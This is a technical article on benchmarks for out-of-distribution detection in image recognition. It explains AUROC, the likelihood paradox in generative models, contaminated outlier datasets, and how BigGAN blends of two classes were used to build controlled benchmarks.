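# Controlled out-of-distribution benchmarks built from GAN samples and blends of two classes

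## What an out-of-distribution benchmark measures and how backgrounds distort it

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. In image recognition, the usual concern is an image of a kind of object that was absent from the training data. A classifier can only assign the image to one of the classes it was trained on, and neural networks often do so with high confidence. A detector running alongside the classifier can hold the image back or pass it to a person. For instance, a tool that identifies species from naturalists' photographs should refer a photograph of an unknown beetle to an expert.

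Researchers judge such detectors with benchmarks, which measure how well a detector separates a collection of familiar images from a collection of unfamiliar ones. Most benchmarks pair two existing sets of photographs. Because backgrounds can distort the results of these benchmarks, Wang, Dai, Wipf and Zhu proposed in 2020 making both collections with a single image generator, BigGAN. One collection holds ordinary samples of two classes, and the other holds images generated from an equal mixture of the two class labels.

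### Scores and the AUROC

An inlier is an image from the distribution the detector was fitted to, and an outlier is an image from any other distribution. The detector gives each image an outlier score, which should be higher for outliers, and flags images that score above a threshold. The right threshold depends on the application, so most papers report a measure that does not require one, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inlier, with ties counting half.

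If three inliers have scores 1, 2 and 4, and three outliers have scores 3, 5 and 6, there are nine ways to pair an outlier with an inlier. The outlier with score 3 scores higher than two of the inliers, and the other two outliers score higher than all three. The outlier therefore has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.89. Perfect separation gives 1, and scores assigned at random give 0.5 on average.

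Now swap the scores, so that the outliers get 1, 2 and 4 and the inliers 3, 5 and 6. Only one pair in nine comes out right, and the AUROC is 0.11. As a detector this is much worse than a coin, yet the scores separate the two groups exactly as well as before, only the wrong way round. Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of 0.11 into 0.89. A value far below 0.5 is therefore evidence of a real difference between the two sets, one that the score ranks in the wrong direction. The catch is that somebody has to know the direction in advance, and it may change from one kind of outlier to the next. (Some papers use scores that run low for outliers and count inliers as the positive class. The two reversals cancel, and the AUROC is the same number.)

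A second measure, common in work on large photograph collections, is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR@95. The researcher sets the threshold to accept 95% of the inliers and measures the share of outliers that it also accepts, so a lower value is better.

### Two kinds of difference

Different properties of the images can produce the same AUROC, so the cause cannot be identified from the score alone. If a detector is fitted to photographs of tarantulas and barn spiders and then tested on a black widow, the difference is semantic because the image shows another kind of object. Shifting the colours of a tarantula photograph towards grey keeps the animal the same and creates a low-level difference, which is one of colour, texture, smoothness or the correlation between neighbouring pixels. If a benchmark is meant to test for new kinds of object, but its outliers also happen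 to be greyer than its inliers, the greyness is a confound because it can produce the score by itself.

The usual terms in the literature are semantic shift and covariate shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines semantic shift as a change to classes that never occur in the training data, and covariate shift as a change in the images that leaves their labels valid. Covariate shift is the broader of the two non-semantic shifts, since it also includes a pencil sketch of a known animal.

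The usual protocol takes inliers from one photograph dataset and outliers from another. A common pair is CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten classes such as dogs, horses and trucks) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). *OpenOOD* (2022), a software package that standardises such comparisons, offers four benchmarks named after their inlier sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It sorts the outliers into near-OOD sets, which are supposed to differ from the inliers only semantically, and far-OOD sets, which also have an obvious covariate shift. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far sets include digits, clothing, textures and scenes.

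A detector can do well on a far set without recognizing objects, and there is evidence that many do. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that existing detectors rely mostly on covariate shift, and that a simple probabilistic model of low-level feature statistics identifies covariate-shifted images almost perfectly. It proposes adding images of known classes in an unfamiliar style to the inliers, so that a detector is penalized for flagging them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) adopted this as a second test mode.

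### The likelihood paradox

The clearest evidence of a problem came from detectors built on deep generative models, which are neural networks fitted to a data distribution. Several kinds of these models can assign a likelihood to an image, and a low likelihood seems a natural sign that the image is an outlier.

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN computes the likelihood one value at a time. An image is a list of n numbers, each between 0 and 255. Given the numbers so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next number, and the log-likelihood of the image is the sum of the log-probabilities of the numbers that actually occur:

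log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Flow models such as Glow take another route. They map the image x through an invertible function f to a point z = f(x) in a space with a simple density, usually a Gaussian, and correct for how much f stretches or squeezes volume near x:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Papers often report the result in bits per dimension, that is, −log₂ p(x) divided by n. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

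In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed likelihoods for unseen images. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, while house numbers from SVHN averaged only 2.39, which means Glow gave the house numbers higher likelihoods. With 3,072 dimensions per image, the gap is about 3,300 bits. Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted, so the gap did not come from a few unusual images. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders behaved the same way. The effect also appeared with other pairs of datasets. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, and models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained networks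 changed almost nothing. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

For a simplified Glow, in which the volume correction is the same for every image, Nalisnick and colleagues could say roughly why. They expanded the log-likelihood to second order around a point and assumed that both datasets have the same mean there, which is nearly true of these two. What remains is

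(mean log p of outliers) − (mean log p of inliers) ≈ ½ · trace[ H · (Σ_out − Σ_in) ]

where H is the curvature of log p and the two Σ are the covariance matrices of the pixel values. With a Gaussian latent density the relevant curvature is negative, so the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. Summed over pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. In other words SVHN sits inside CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and less spread. The expansion is crude, but it makes a prediction that anyone can check: greying an image, which shrinks the variance, should raise its likelihood. It does, for both datasets. The object in the picture plays no part in the formula.

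### Backgrounds and complexity

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked for the cause in the background. They had met the same failure in bacterial DNA sequences, where the likelihood followed the share of the letters G and C more than any pattern specific to the known bacteria. For images, they trained a PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST and got an AUROC of 0.091 with handwritten digits as outliers. Background pixels are zero in both datasets, so the extent of the background is easy to measure. The share of zero pixels correlated with an image's log-likelihood at 0.85, and a pixel-by-pixel plot of the likelihood showed that these pixels dominated the total. Digits are thin strokes on a large black background, and black pixels that follow other black pixels are easy to predict.

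Their correction is to subtract a second model. Assume that an image splits into a background part and an object part, and that the two are independent, so that p(x) = p · p(object). Train one model on the inliers as usual. Train another, p₀, on copies in which random noise has replaced perhaps 10 to 20% of the pixel values, enough to wreck the objects and leave the general statistics in place. If the two models describe backgrounds equally well, the background terms cancel in

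LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

and only the object terms remain. With this score the AUROC for clothes against digits rose from 0.091 to 0.996, and for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.095 to about 0.93.

The evidence is stronger for the first pair than for the second. On black-and-white digits, the correlation with empty pixels is direct. Colour photographs have no such marker, so the argument there rests mainly on the improvement from subtracting the second model, which does not show exactly what the subtraction removed. Subtraction also does not always help. *Resultant* (2024) shows that the average gain over plain likelihood equals the mean of log p₀ over the outliers minus its mean over the inliers, so the ratio widens the gap only when the background model also assigns the outliers a higher log-likelihood on average. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field,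 adds the practical objection that the user must first identify the data's background statistics and then train a model for them.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) offered a broader explanation in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They ranked twelve datasets by their likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Images of one constant colour had the highest likelihood, followed by the sparse grey-scale sets, and random noise had the lowest. To test whether simplicity was the cause, they averaged the pixels of noise images in blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and scaled the results back to full size. Only the coarseness of the noise changed, and the likelihood rose at every step. Noise has neither object nor background, so this experiment supports complexity as the more general explanation, with a large empty background as one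 way for an image to be simple.

They then measured complexity as the size of the image file after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10 the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was −0.90 or stronger with every compressor they tried. A more telling number, to my mind the plainest in this literature, concerns SVHN:

 is the AUROC of the file size alone. It was 0.077, against 0.083 for Glow's likelihood. A general-purpose compressor that has never been fitted to CIFAR-10 ranks the two datasets almost exactly as the trained network does.

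The correction follows the same pattern as before, with the compressor in the role of the background model. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension, the outlier score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/n − L(x)

With Glow and the best compressor, FLIF, this score raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. The results on CIFAR-100 matter more, because its photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 in style but mostly show other objects. There the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow, and from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++. Even 0.736 overstates the method's performance, because Serrà and colleagues compared outliers with the training images, and by the same score CIFAR-10's own test images reached 0.618, where 0.5 would be right. So the score separates datasets only weakly when their low-level differences are small. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion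 Probabilistic Models* (2023) also found the complexity effect in diffusion models, a newer type that generates images by removing noise step by step.

A rival explanation is that the test is at fault rather than the model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, start from the fact that in high dimensions, samples can fall outside the region of highest density. A Gaussian in a thousand dimensions is densest at its centre, yet its samples almost never land there. An unusually high likelihood is therefore as suspect as an unusually low one, an idea that Wang and colleagues later developed into a test for white noise. A simple two-sided score is the distance of an image's log-likelihood from the average. In Serrà and colleagues' experiments with Glow, this score raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.845,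 which confirms that the original score had already separated the datasets, but lowered it on celebrity faces from 0.621 to 0.458.

These accounts disagree about the mechanism and the remedy. The disagreement matters less for benchmark design, because under any of them a likelihood can rank CIFAR-10 against SVHN, correctly or incorrectly, regardless of what the images show.

### Tests for a new kind of object

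Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that, in practice, a recognition system should tolerate a new camera or compression format but raise an alarm at a new kind of object. A benchmark that rewards both kinds of alarm may therefore favour the wrong detector. Whether a change counts as semantic depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a program that classifies scenes, but should make no difference to one that recognises beds.

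To show how easy the existing tests were, they fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, channel by channel. Such a model captures which colour values are common but nothing about shapes. They scored it by average precision, which measures how many of the flagged images are true outliers, averaged over thresholds. It scored between 96.8% and 99.8% on four of the five usual outlier sets, but only 58.1% on the fifth, a set of cropped scenes (LSUN). Those crops are mostly uniform in colour and texture, and measuring only the strength of their edges gave about 87.5%. Wang and colleagues later solved standard benchmarks with a linear test.

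Ahmed and Courville instead recommend holding out one class of a dataset, training on the others, and treating the missing class as the outlier, repeating this for every class. Inliers and outliers then come from the same collection. On CIFAR-10, the three-Gaussian model's score fell to 11.2%. Chance is 10%, because one test image in ten is an outlier. Real detectors also scored low. The standard baseline, which flags images when the classifier's highest class probability (the maximum softmax probability, or MSP) is low, averaged 34.9%, although its classifiers labeled images from the known classes correctly 96% of the time. Training the network to predict image rotations as a side task raised the baseline's average to 40.2%.

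For ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, Yang and colleagues pursued the same aim by selecting outliers from the larger ImageNet collection, which was collected by the same procedure. They removed classes that overlap with the inliers in name or appearance, which left 31,807 images of 637 classes in a set called ImageNet-OOD. Three newer detectors had beaten the MSP baseline by 3.3, 4.3 and 5.5 AUROC points on OpenImage-O, an outlier set from another source. On ImageNet-OOD, the first beat the baseline by 0.7 points, the second matched it and the third fell 0.3 points below it. Most of their advantage on OpenImage-O apparently came from the change of source.

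The same paper also tested detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no inliers, so every AUROC should be near 0.5, as it was on ImageNet-OOD. But the detectors somewhat consistently flagged blurred photographs as outliers and passed noisy ones as inliers, so part of their response to low-level differences exists before any learning.

A reasonable objection to purely semantic tests is that they leave out blurred images of known classes, which may well cause mistakes that an engineer wants to prevent. Yang and colleagues treat detecting such mistakes as a separate task, failure detection, and find that the plain MSP baseline does best at it. This partly answers the objection, since a benchmark for new objects need not measure everything worth detecting. However, its scores should not be read as measuring the detection of new objects when they reflect something else.

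### Outliers that are not outliers

A second defect of photographic benchmarks is that many of their images are wrongly labeled as outliers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the outlier sets commonly used for ImageNet. An image should count as an outlier only if it contains no object from the 1,000 inlier classes. The share of images that failed this condition was 59.5% in Places (a set of scenes), 57.0% in Species and 53.4% in the easy half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB). It was below 5% in only two sets.

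Some of this contamination comes from class names. Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". The rest is incidental, as when a striped texture turns out to be a zebra or a table knife lies next to a plate. Either way, the better recogniser can score worse. In one photograph, a flying fox, a true outlier, hangs in front of some oranges, an ImageNet class. A strong network recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker one mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey with low confidence and rejected the image, which counted as correct. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed false positives contained an inlier object. Bitterwolf and colleagues offered a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by eye.

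Three years later, researchers still use the uncleaned sets and the older protocol. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) lists digits, house numbers, textures and scenes among its tests of semantic shift. *ClusterMine* (2025) calls four outlier sets for ImageNet questionable, with an unknown amount of semantic overlap. In the most detailed recent comparison, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong current classifier. The table shows their best FPR@95 and AUROC on each outlier set, alongside the contamination rates from the 2023 audit.

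| Outlier set | Images with an inlier object (2023) | Best FPR@95 (2026) | Best AUROC (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 0.946 |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 0.884 |
| SSB easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 0.921 |
| SSB hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | removed by hand | 16.9% | 0.967 |
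| ImageNet-OOD | removed by hand | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | removed by hand | 65.0% | 0.842 |

About 59.5% of the images in Places contain a familiar object (±5 points, given the sample size), but the best detector accepted only 25.3% of the set. Even if every accepted image contained a familiar object, the detector rejected more than half of the images that do. The benchmark counts all those rejections as successes. The objects may have been too small to detect, or the look of a scene photograph may have been enough to cause a rejection.

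Fi-ImageNet-1k takes its outliers from labelling errors in ImageNet's own validation set. They are 655 photographs that the original annotators filed under one of the 1,000 classes but that show something else. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that NINCO and ImageNet-OOD have clean labels but import pictures from outside the standard ImageNet pipeline, so they may still carry a covariate shift. No detector they tried on their own set, including ones that compare an image with lists of class names, got its FPR@95 below 51%. Part of that difficulty is unrelated to removing confounds, because these images had already fooled a human checker, and 358 of the 655 show a close sibling of the class they were filed under, such as another breed or a related species. By AUROC, the set is no harder than ImageNet-1k-OOD. The cleanest natural benchmark now available therefore matches the source of the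 images but also makes the objects more alike, and a low score on it could come from either change.

Selecting and cleaning photographs also leaves one confound in place, because a photograph of an object also shows its surroundings. Ahmed and Courville noticed this in their own held-out classes, where ringneck snakes often appear in a person's hand because they are small, and race cars appear on race tracks. A detector could flag the snake because of the hand. To test whether the detector responds to the snake itself, a benchmark has to change the object and keep everything else fixed, including the background, colours, smoothness and the process that made the image.

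## How BigGAN generates a class and a blend of two classes

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, the noise vector, into an image. The discriminator D receives either such an image or a photograph from the training set, and outputs the probability that it is a photograph. In the original formulation, training looks for the solution of

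min over G, max over D: E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

where x is a photograph and E is an average over many draws. Training adjusts D to raise this value, by scoring photographs near 1 and generated images near 0, and adjusts G to lower it. G never receives a photograph as input. It learns only through D, whose gradient indicates how each pixel would have to change for the image to pass more easily. Once training ends, G alone is enough to make new images. Unlike PixelCNN or Glow, a GAN computes no likelihood, so in the benchmark it only supplies the images, and other models do the detecting.

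BigGAN is a single GAN that generates images of many classes. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained it on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at resolutions of 128, 256 and 512 pixels. Besides the noise vector z, it takes a class vector c, a list of 1,000 numbers with a 1 for the wanted class and 0 everywhere else. Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, state that images with the same c should belong to the same class, and that different values of z should cover the range of that class. Training pushes the network towards this behaviour, but nothing in the architecture enforces it.

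BigGAN's generator does not appear to simply reproduce its training photographs. Brock and colleagues searched the training set for the nearest neighbours of generated images, both by pixels and by the features of trained classifiers, and the closest photographs looked clearly different. The discriminator, however, does memorise the training images. It classified over 98% of them correctly, but only 50 to 55% of ImageNet's validation images, which is no better than guessing.

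### The variant in the benchmark

Brock and colleagues published two architectures, BigGAN and the later BigGAN-deep. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, write only "BigGAN", but a footnote points to the software package pytorch-pretrained-BigGAN. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *PyTorch pretrained BigGAN*, the package supplies only the "deep" versions. Its 128-pixel model has 50.4 million parameters, which is the figure that Brock and colleagues give for the BigGAN-deep generator, against 70.4 million for the original. The noise vector points the same way. Wang and colleagues give it 128 entries, while the original BigGAN takes 120 at this resolution. The benchmark's images therefore come from BigGAN-deep. (The documentation needs some care. Elsewhere it lists the same model with 110 million parameters and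 12 "heads", apparently a leftover from the manual of a language model.)

BigGAN-deep is four times as deep as the original BigGAN and makes better images. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard classifier computes for generated and real images, is 5.7 at 128 pixels, against 8.7 for the original (lower is better). The original splits the noise z into chunks of 20 numbers and sends each chunk to a different stage of the network, while BigGAN-deep sends all of z to every stage. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes the original design under the name BigGAN.

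### From class vector to image

The first step turns the class vector into a shorter list of 128 numbers, the class embedding:

e = W c

W is a learned matrix with 128 rows and 1,000 columns. If c has a single 1 at class i, the product is column i of W, written wᵢ. The generator joins e to z to form a list h of 256 numbers. A linear layer turns h into a 4×4 grid with 2,048 channels, each of which maps how strongly one learned feature is present at each position. Ten blocks of layers then process this grid, and five of them each double its width and height, bringing it to 128×128. A last layer converts the channels into red, green and blue.

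The class enters again at every block, through layers called conditional batch normalisation. Each of the ten blocks has four of them. In the Hugging Face code, such a layer subtracts a stored mean μ from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation σ, and then applies a gain γ and a bias β that depend on h:

y = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β, with γ = 1 + A h and β = B h

A and B are matrices that each layer learns for itself. A function called ReLU follows, which replaces negative values with zero.

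A class can use its gain γ and bias β to switch a feature nearly on or nearly off, because the result passes through ReLU. As He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpreting Class Conditional GANs with Channel Awareness*, a normalised value gets through ReLU only if it exceeds −β/γ (for a positive gain). If the gain is 1 and the normalised values follow a normal distribution, a bias of 1 puts the cut-off at −1, and about 84% of the values get through. A bias of −2 raises the cut-off to 2, and only about 2% get through.

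He and colleagues tested this on the original BigGAN at 256 pixels. They ranked the channels by how far each class opens them. Setting the top-ranked channels to zero removed the fur of a Japanese spaniel, the stem of a mushroom or the structure of a castle, while zeroing the lowest-ranked ones changed almost nothing. They also compared the top 100 channels of different classes. Similar classes shared several, but classes as different as cars and dogs shared hardly any.

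### Blends, new poses and double exposures

Three operations that produce something "between" two images are easy to confuse. The table gives the halfway point for each, where cᵢ and cⱼ are the class vectors of two classes.

| Operation | Formula | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Moving z within a class | G(½z₁ + ½z₂, cᵢ) | The same kind of object in another pose or setting |
| Moving c between classes | G(z, ½cᵢ + ½cⱼ) | One image with features of both classes |
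| Averaging pixels | ½G(z, cᵢ) + ½G(z, cⱼ) | A double exposure of two ordinary images |

The blends in the benchmark come only from changes to the class vector, c. Wang and colleagues set c to 0.5 at positions i and j and to 0 elsewhere. The package needs no modification to accept this vector, because its class embedding is an ordinary matrix multiplication, which works for any numbers.

Since e is linear in c, the generator receives the midpoint of the two class embeddings:

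e = W(½cᵢ + ½cⱼ) = ½wᵢ + ½wⱼ

The midpoint is usually shorter than either embedding. Its squared length is

‖e‖² = ¼( ‖wᵢ‖² + ‖wⱼ‖² + 2 wᵢ·wⱼ )

If both embeddings have length L and are orthogonal, wᵢ·wⱼ is zero and the midpoint's length ‖e‖ is L/√2, or about 0.71 L. More generally, if the angle between them is θ, the length is L·cos(θ/2), which gives 0.87 L at 60° and 0.5 L at 120°. Orthogonality is an assumption, and it cannot hold for all classes at once, because a 128-dimensional space has at most 128 mutually orthogonal directions. But random directions in such a space are nearly orthogonal, with cosines typically within 0.09 of zero, which gives a midpoint length between about 0.67 L and 0.74 L. Two breeds of dog probably have more similar embeddings, so their midpoint would be longer.

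A shorter embedding weakens the class signal, because the class shifts the gains and biases by amounts proportional to e. A researcher could restore the length by entering 0.71 for each class instead of 0.5, but the gains and biases would then no longer be the averages of those for the two classes.

### Why the result is not an average of two images

With c at the halfway point and z fixed, every gain and bias in the network is the average of its values for the two classes. The ReLUs, starting in the first block, make the rest of the network nonlinear, so the blend is not simply the two classes' images superimposed.

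For example, one channel at one position might have a normalised value of 0.5 and a gain of 1 for both classes, with a bias of 1.5 for class i and −3.5 for class j. Class i then gives 2, and class j gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0, so the average of the two outputs is 1. The blend has a bias of −1, which gives −0.5, or 0 after ReLU. The blend therefore loses a feature that averaging the two outputs would keep at half strength. With biases of 3.5 and −1.5, the blend keeps the feature, but at 1.5 rather than the average of 2.

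Both cases follow from the convexity of ReLU, which means that for the same incoming value, the blend's output can never exceed the average of the two classes' outputs. This holds only for a single layer. The next layer multiplies its inputs by positive and negative weights, its incoming values already differ between the classes, and its gains multiply those values. After forty such layers, no simple rule predicts whether the blend will be fainter, smoother or busier than the endpoint images.

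### An input from outside the training data

Every ImageNet photograph carries one label, so every class vector used in training has a single 1. The generator is therefore trained at only 1,000 isolated points in the 128-dimensional embedding space. The discriminator compares generated images with photographs of the requested class, and there are no photographs for "half bus, half vending machine". The training objective doesn't determine what the generator should draw for such a blend, so the output depends on how smoothly the trained network interpolates between the class embeddings. The stored means and standard deviations add a small mismatch, since they presumably come from ordinary class vectors and may not fit the values that a blend produces.

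Training covers the space between two noise vectors much better than the space between two class embeddings, because it draws z from a continuous distribution. The midpoint of two independent noise vectors is also about 0.71 times as long as either, but separate evidence, described below, indicates that the generator can handle short noise vectors. The evidence that it can handle short class embeddings comes from the blends themselves.

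Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, had already blended classes in an earlier GAN whose class information also entered through gains and biases. They mixed the parameters of two classes directly and kept z fixed. Their published sequences run from a geyser through a Tibetan terrier and a mushroom to a robin, and from a yurt to a castle. They report meaningful images even when the two classes are very different. Brock and colleagues show similar sequences for BigGAN. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose which images to print, and neither group measured how often a halfway image shows a recognisable object.

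Two classes can also be combined in other ways. He and colleagues transplanted the channels most relevant to one class into an image of another, and found that this fused shape and appearance better than mixing the class embeddings layer by layer. Their comparison is visual and does not include the 0.5/0.5 midpoint, but it suggests that a hybrid's appearance depends on how the classes are combined as well as on which classes are used.

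The original discriminator might have provided a further check by scoring the blends for realism, but according to Hugging Face, its weights were never released.

### Truncation

During training, each entry of z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. When making images, users often restrict the entries to smaller values. Brock and colleagues call this the truncation trick and define it as redrawing any entry whose size exceeds a threshold until it no longer does. For example, if z had only four entries, (0.3, −1.7, 0.9, 2.2), and the threshold were 1, the second and fourth would be redrawn, and the result might be (0.3, −0.4, 0.9, 0.6).

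Suppose one entry controlled the direction of a dog's head, from far left at −2 to far right at 2. Extreme values are rare in training, so the generator may draw the corresponding heads badly. A threshold of 1 removes these failures, but it also removes every dog that looks far to one side. As the threshold approaches zero, all images of a class become nearly identical.

Brock and colleagues measured the trade-off with two scores. The Inception Score rises when a classifier assigns each image confidently to one class and the whole collection covers many classes, but it does not penalise a lack of variety within a class. FID does. For BigGAN-deep at 128 pixels, the Inception Score is about 125 without truncation and 253 at its highest, where truncation is strong. Over the same range, FID worsens from 5.7 to about 25. (ImageNet's own validation photographs have an Inception Score of 166, so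 the strongly truncated images are easier to classify than real ones.)

Some of the larger models produced oversaturated images when given truncated noise, because small noise vectors are unlike those used in training. Brock and colleagues found that only 16% of models trained without a weight penalty that discourages similarity between filters tolerated truncation, compared with 60% of those trained with it. The penalty is meant to make the generator respond smoothly to its input. How a generator handles unfamiliar inputs therefore depends partly on its training, which is a reason for some caution about blends too.

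The usual BigGAN code defines truncation differently from the paper, which matters for reproducing the benchmark. TensorFlow's BigGAN notebook draws each entry from a normal distribution cut off at ±2, then multiplies it by the truncation value. A value of 0.5 therefore gives entries a range of ±1 and a standard deviation of about 0.44. Under the paper's definition, a threshold of 0.5 gives a range of ±0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.28, so the same value produces more variety in the code. Wang and colleagues used values of 0.7 and 0.8 but describe them only as the parameter of a truncated normal distribution.

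### Keeping the noise and changing the class

If z stays fixed while c changes, the images often keep the same pose. The TensorFlow notebook demonstrates this with a golden retriever and a hen. By default, it uses the same random seed for both and shows five steps from one to the other, with the half-and-half blend as the third. Sanderson's *BigGAN interpolations* includes animations in which quite different animals keep the same pose and a cat's eyes turn into a dog's. In one animation z also changes, and so does the pose.

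The architecture makes this plausible. A channel's gain is 1 plus contributions from z and e, and the contribution from z does not depend on the class. He et al. found supporting evidence in the original BigGAN. For each class, they selected the ten channels in each layer that responded most to z. In eleven of the twelve layers, at least one channel was selected for all 1,000 classes. When they selected channels by their response to the class instead, no layer had such a channel. Changing one of the shared channels had a very similar visible effect on unrelated classes. Because z also helps set the first 4×4 grid, the picture's broad layout, and sometimes its background, can carry over too.

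However, none of this is guaranteed. Training never compares two classes at the same z, so it doesn't penalize the generator if an entry of z that turns a dog's head changes the lighting on a bus. Some properties of one class have no counterpart in another. A mushroom, for example, does not face left or right. BigGAN also has no separate input for the background. The class embedding influences the whole picture, so a generator that has learned sea snakes from underwater photographs will tend to draw water around them.

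Brock and colleagues found that pose often stayed the same when they changed the class c but kept the noise vector z. In one row of their images, however, greyness changed, and they conclude that z and c encode it jointly. Nalisnick and colleagues found that greying an image was enough to raise its likelihood. Images of different classes generated from the same noise vector can therefore share a pose but differ in greyness, a low-level confound that the benchmark should exclude.

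The evidence also comes mostly from models related to the one in the benchmark. Miyato and Koyama used an older generator, and He and colleagues mainly studied the original BigGAN. The TensorFlow notebook does load BigGAN-deep, at 256 pixels, but it gives only examples, without measurements. Wang and colleagues do not mention reusing the same noise vectors for endpoint images and blends. If the vectors were not reused, the endpoint images and blends share at most the distribution of z, so pose and layout can match only on average over many images.

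## The three BigGAN benchmarks of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues built three benchmarks in the same way, each from a pair of ImageNet classes: sea snake and electric ray, bus and vending machine, and elephant and magpie. They picked the pairs by hand so that the two classes would have similar backgrounds. Sea snakes and electric rays, for example, both tend to appear under water. They report no measurement of this similarity.

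### From class pair to test image

To make one image, Wang and colleagues draw a noise vector from a truncated normal distribution and give it to BigGAN together with a class vector, which contains either one of the two classes or half of each. BigGAN returns an image of 128 by 128 pixels. They then crop a fraction τ of the side length from each edge, which leaves (1 − 2τ)² of the area, and shrink the rest to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR image. The table gives their settings and the resulting crops.

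| Class pair | Truncation | τ | Width after crop | Area kept | Source pixels per final pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea snake / electric ray | 0.8 | 0.25 | 64 | 25% | 2 × 2 |
| Bus / vending machine | 0.7 | 0.125 | 96 | 56% | 3 × 3 |
| Elephant / magpie | 0.8 | 0.25 | 64 | 25% | 2 × 2 |

The crop is meant to preserve detail. Shrinking the full image would merge each 4-by-4 block of pixels into one, whereas shrinking a 64-pixel crop merges only 2-by-2 blocks. The crop probably also removes a lot of background, because the object usually sits near the middle. The bus/vending machine pair keeps a wider view and loses more detail, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the other two pairs' scores.

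In each benchmark, the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images undergo the same cropping and downsizing. This matters because resizing alone can determine a result. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, describe an earlier detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller images, which blurs them, but 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones instead.

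For each benchmark, Wang and colleagues generated 200,000 images and used 160,000 (80%) for training, which leaves 40,000 for testing. The training set is more than three times as large as CIFAR-10's. They do not explain how many of the 200,000 images are blends and how many are ordinary.

Wang and colleagues leave out two other details needed to rebuild the benchmarks exactly. The first is which ImageNet classes they mean by "bus" and "elephant". ImageNet has school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses, and both African and Indian elephants, but no class called simply "bus" or "elephant". Wang and colleagues also do not say whether their truncation values follow Brock and colleagues' definition or the one in the usual BigGAN code.

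### Which side holds the inliers

A more serious ambiguity is which images are the outliers. In the main text, Wang and colleagues use the blends as inliers and the ordinary images of the two classes as outliers. In the appendix, they say they use the half-and-half class vector "to generate the outliers", which reverses the roles. The contradiction appears in both the October 2020 preprint and the published supplement.

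The main text is probably right. The appendix's own figure of sample images shows one panel of inliers and two panels of outliers for each benchmark, which is consistent with the inliers being one kind of blend and the outliers being two ordinary classes. The scores are weak evidence for the same reading. Images from two classes will usually vary more than images of one kind of blend, and by the variance argument of Nalisnick and colleagues, the more varied set tends to get lower likelihoods. If the blends are the inliers, a test that flags low likelihoods should therefore score above 0.5, and it does for every model on all three benchmarks. But a model that fitted its training data well would score above 0.5 in either arrangement. The code that accompanies the paper could settle the matter.

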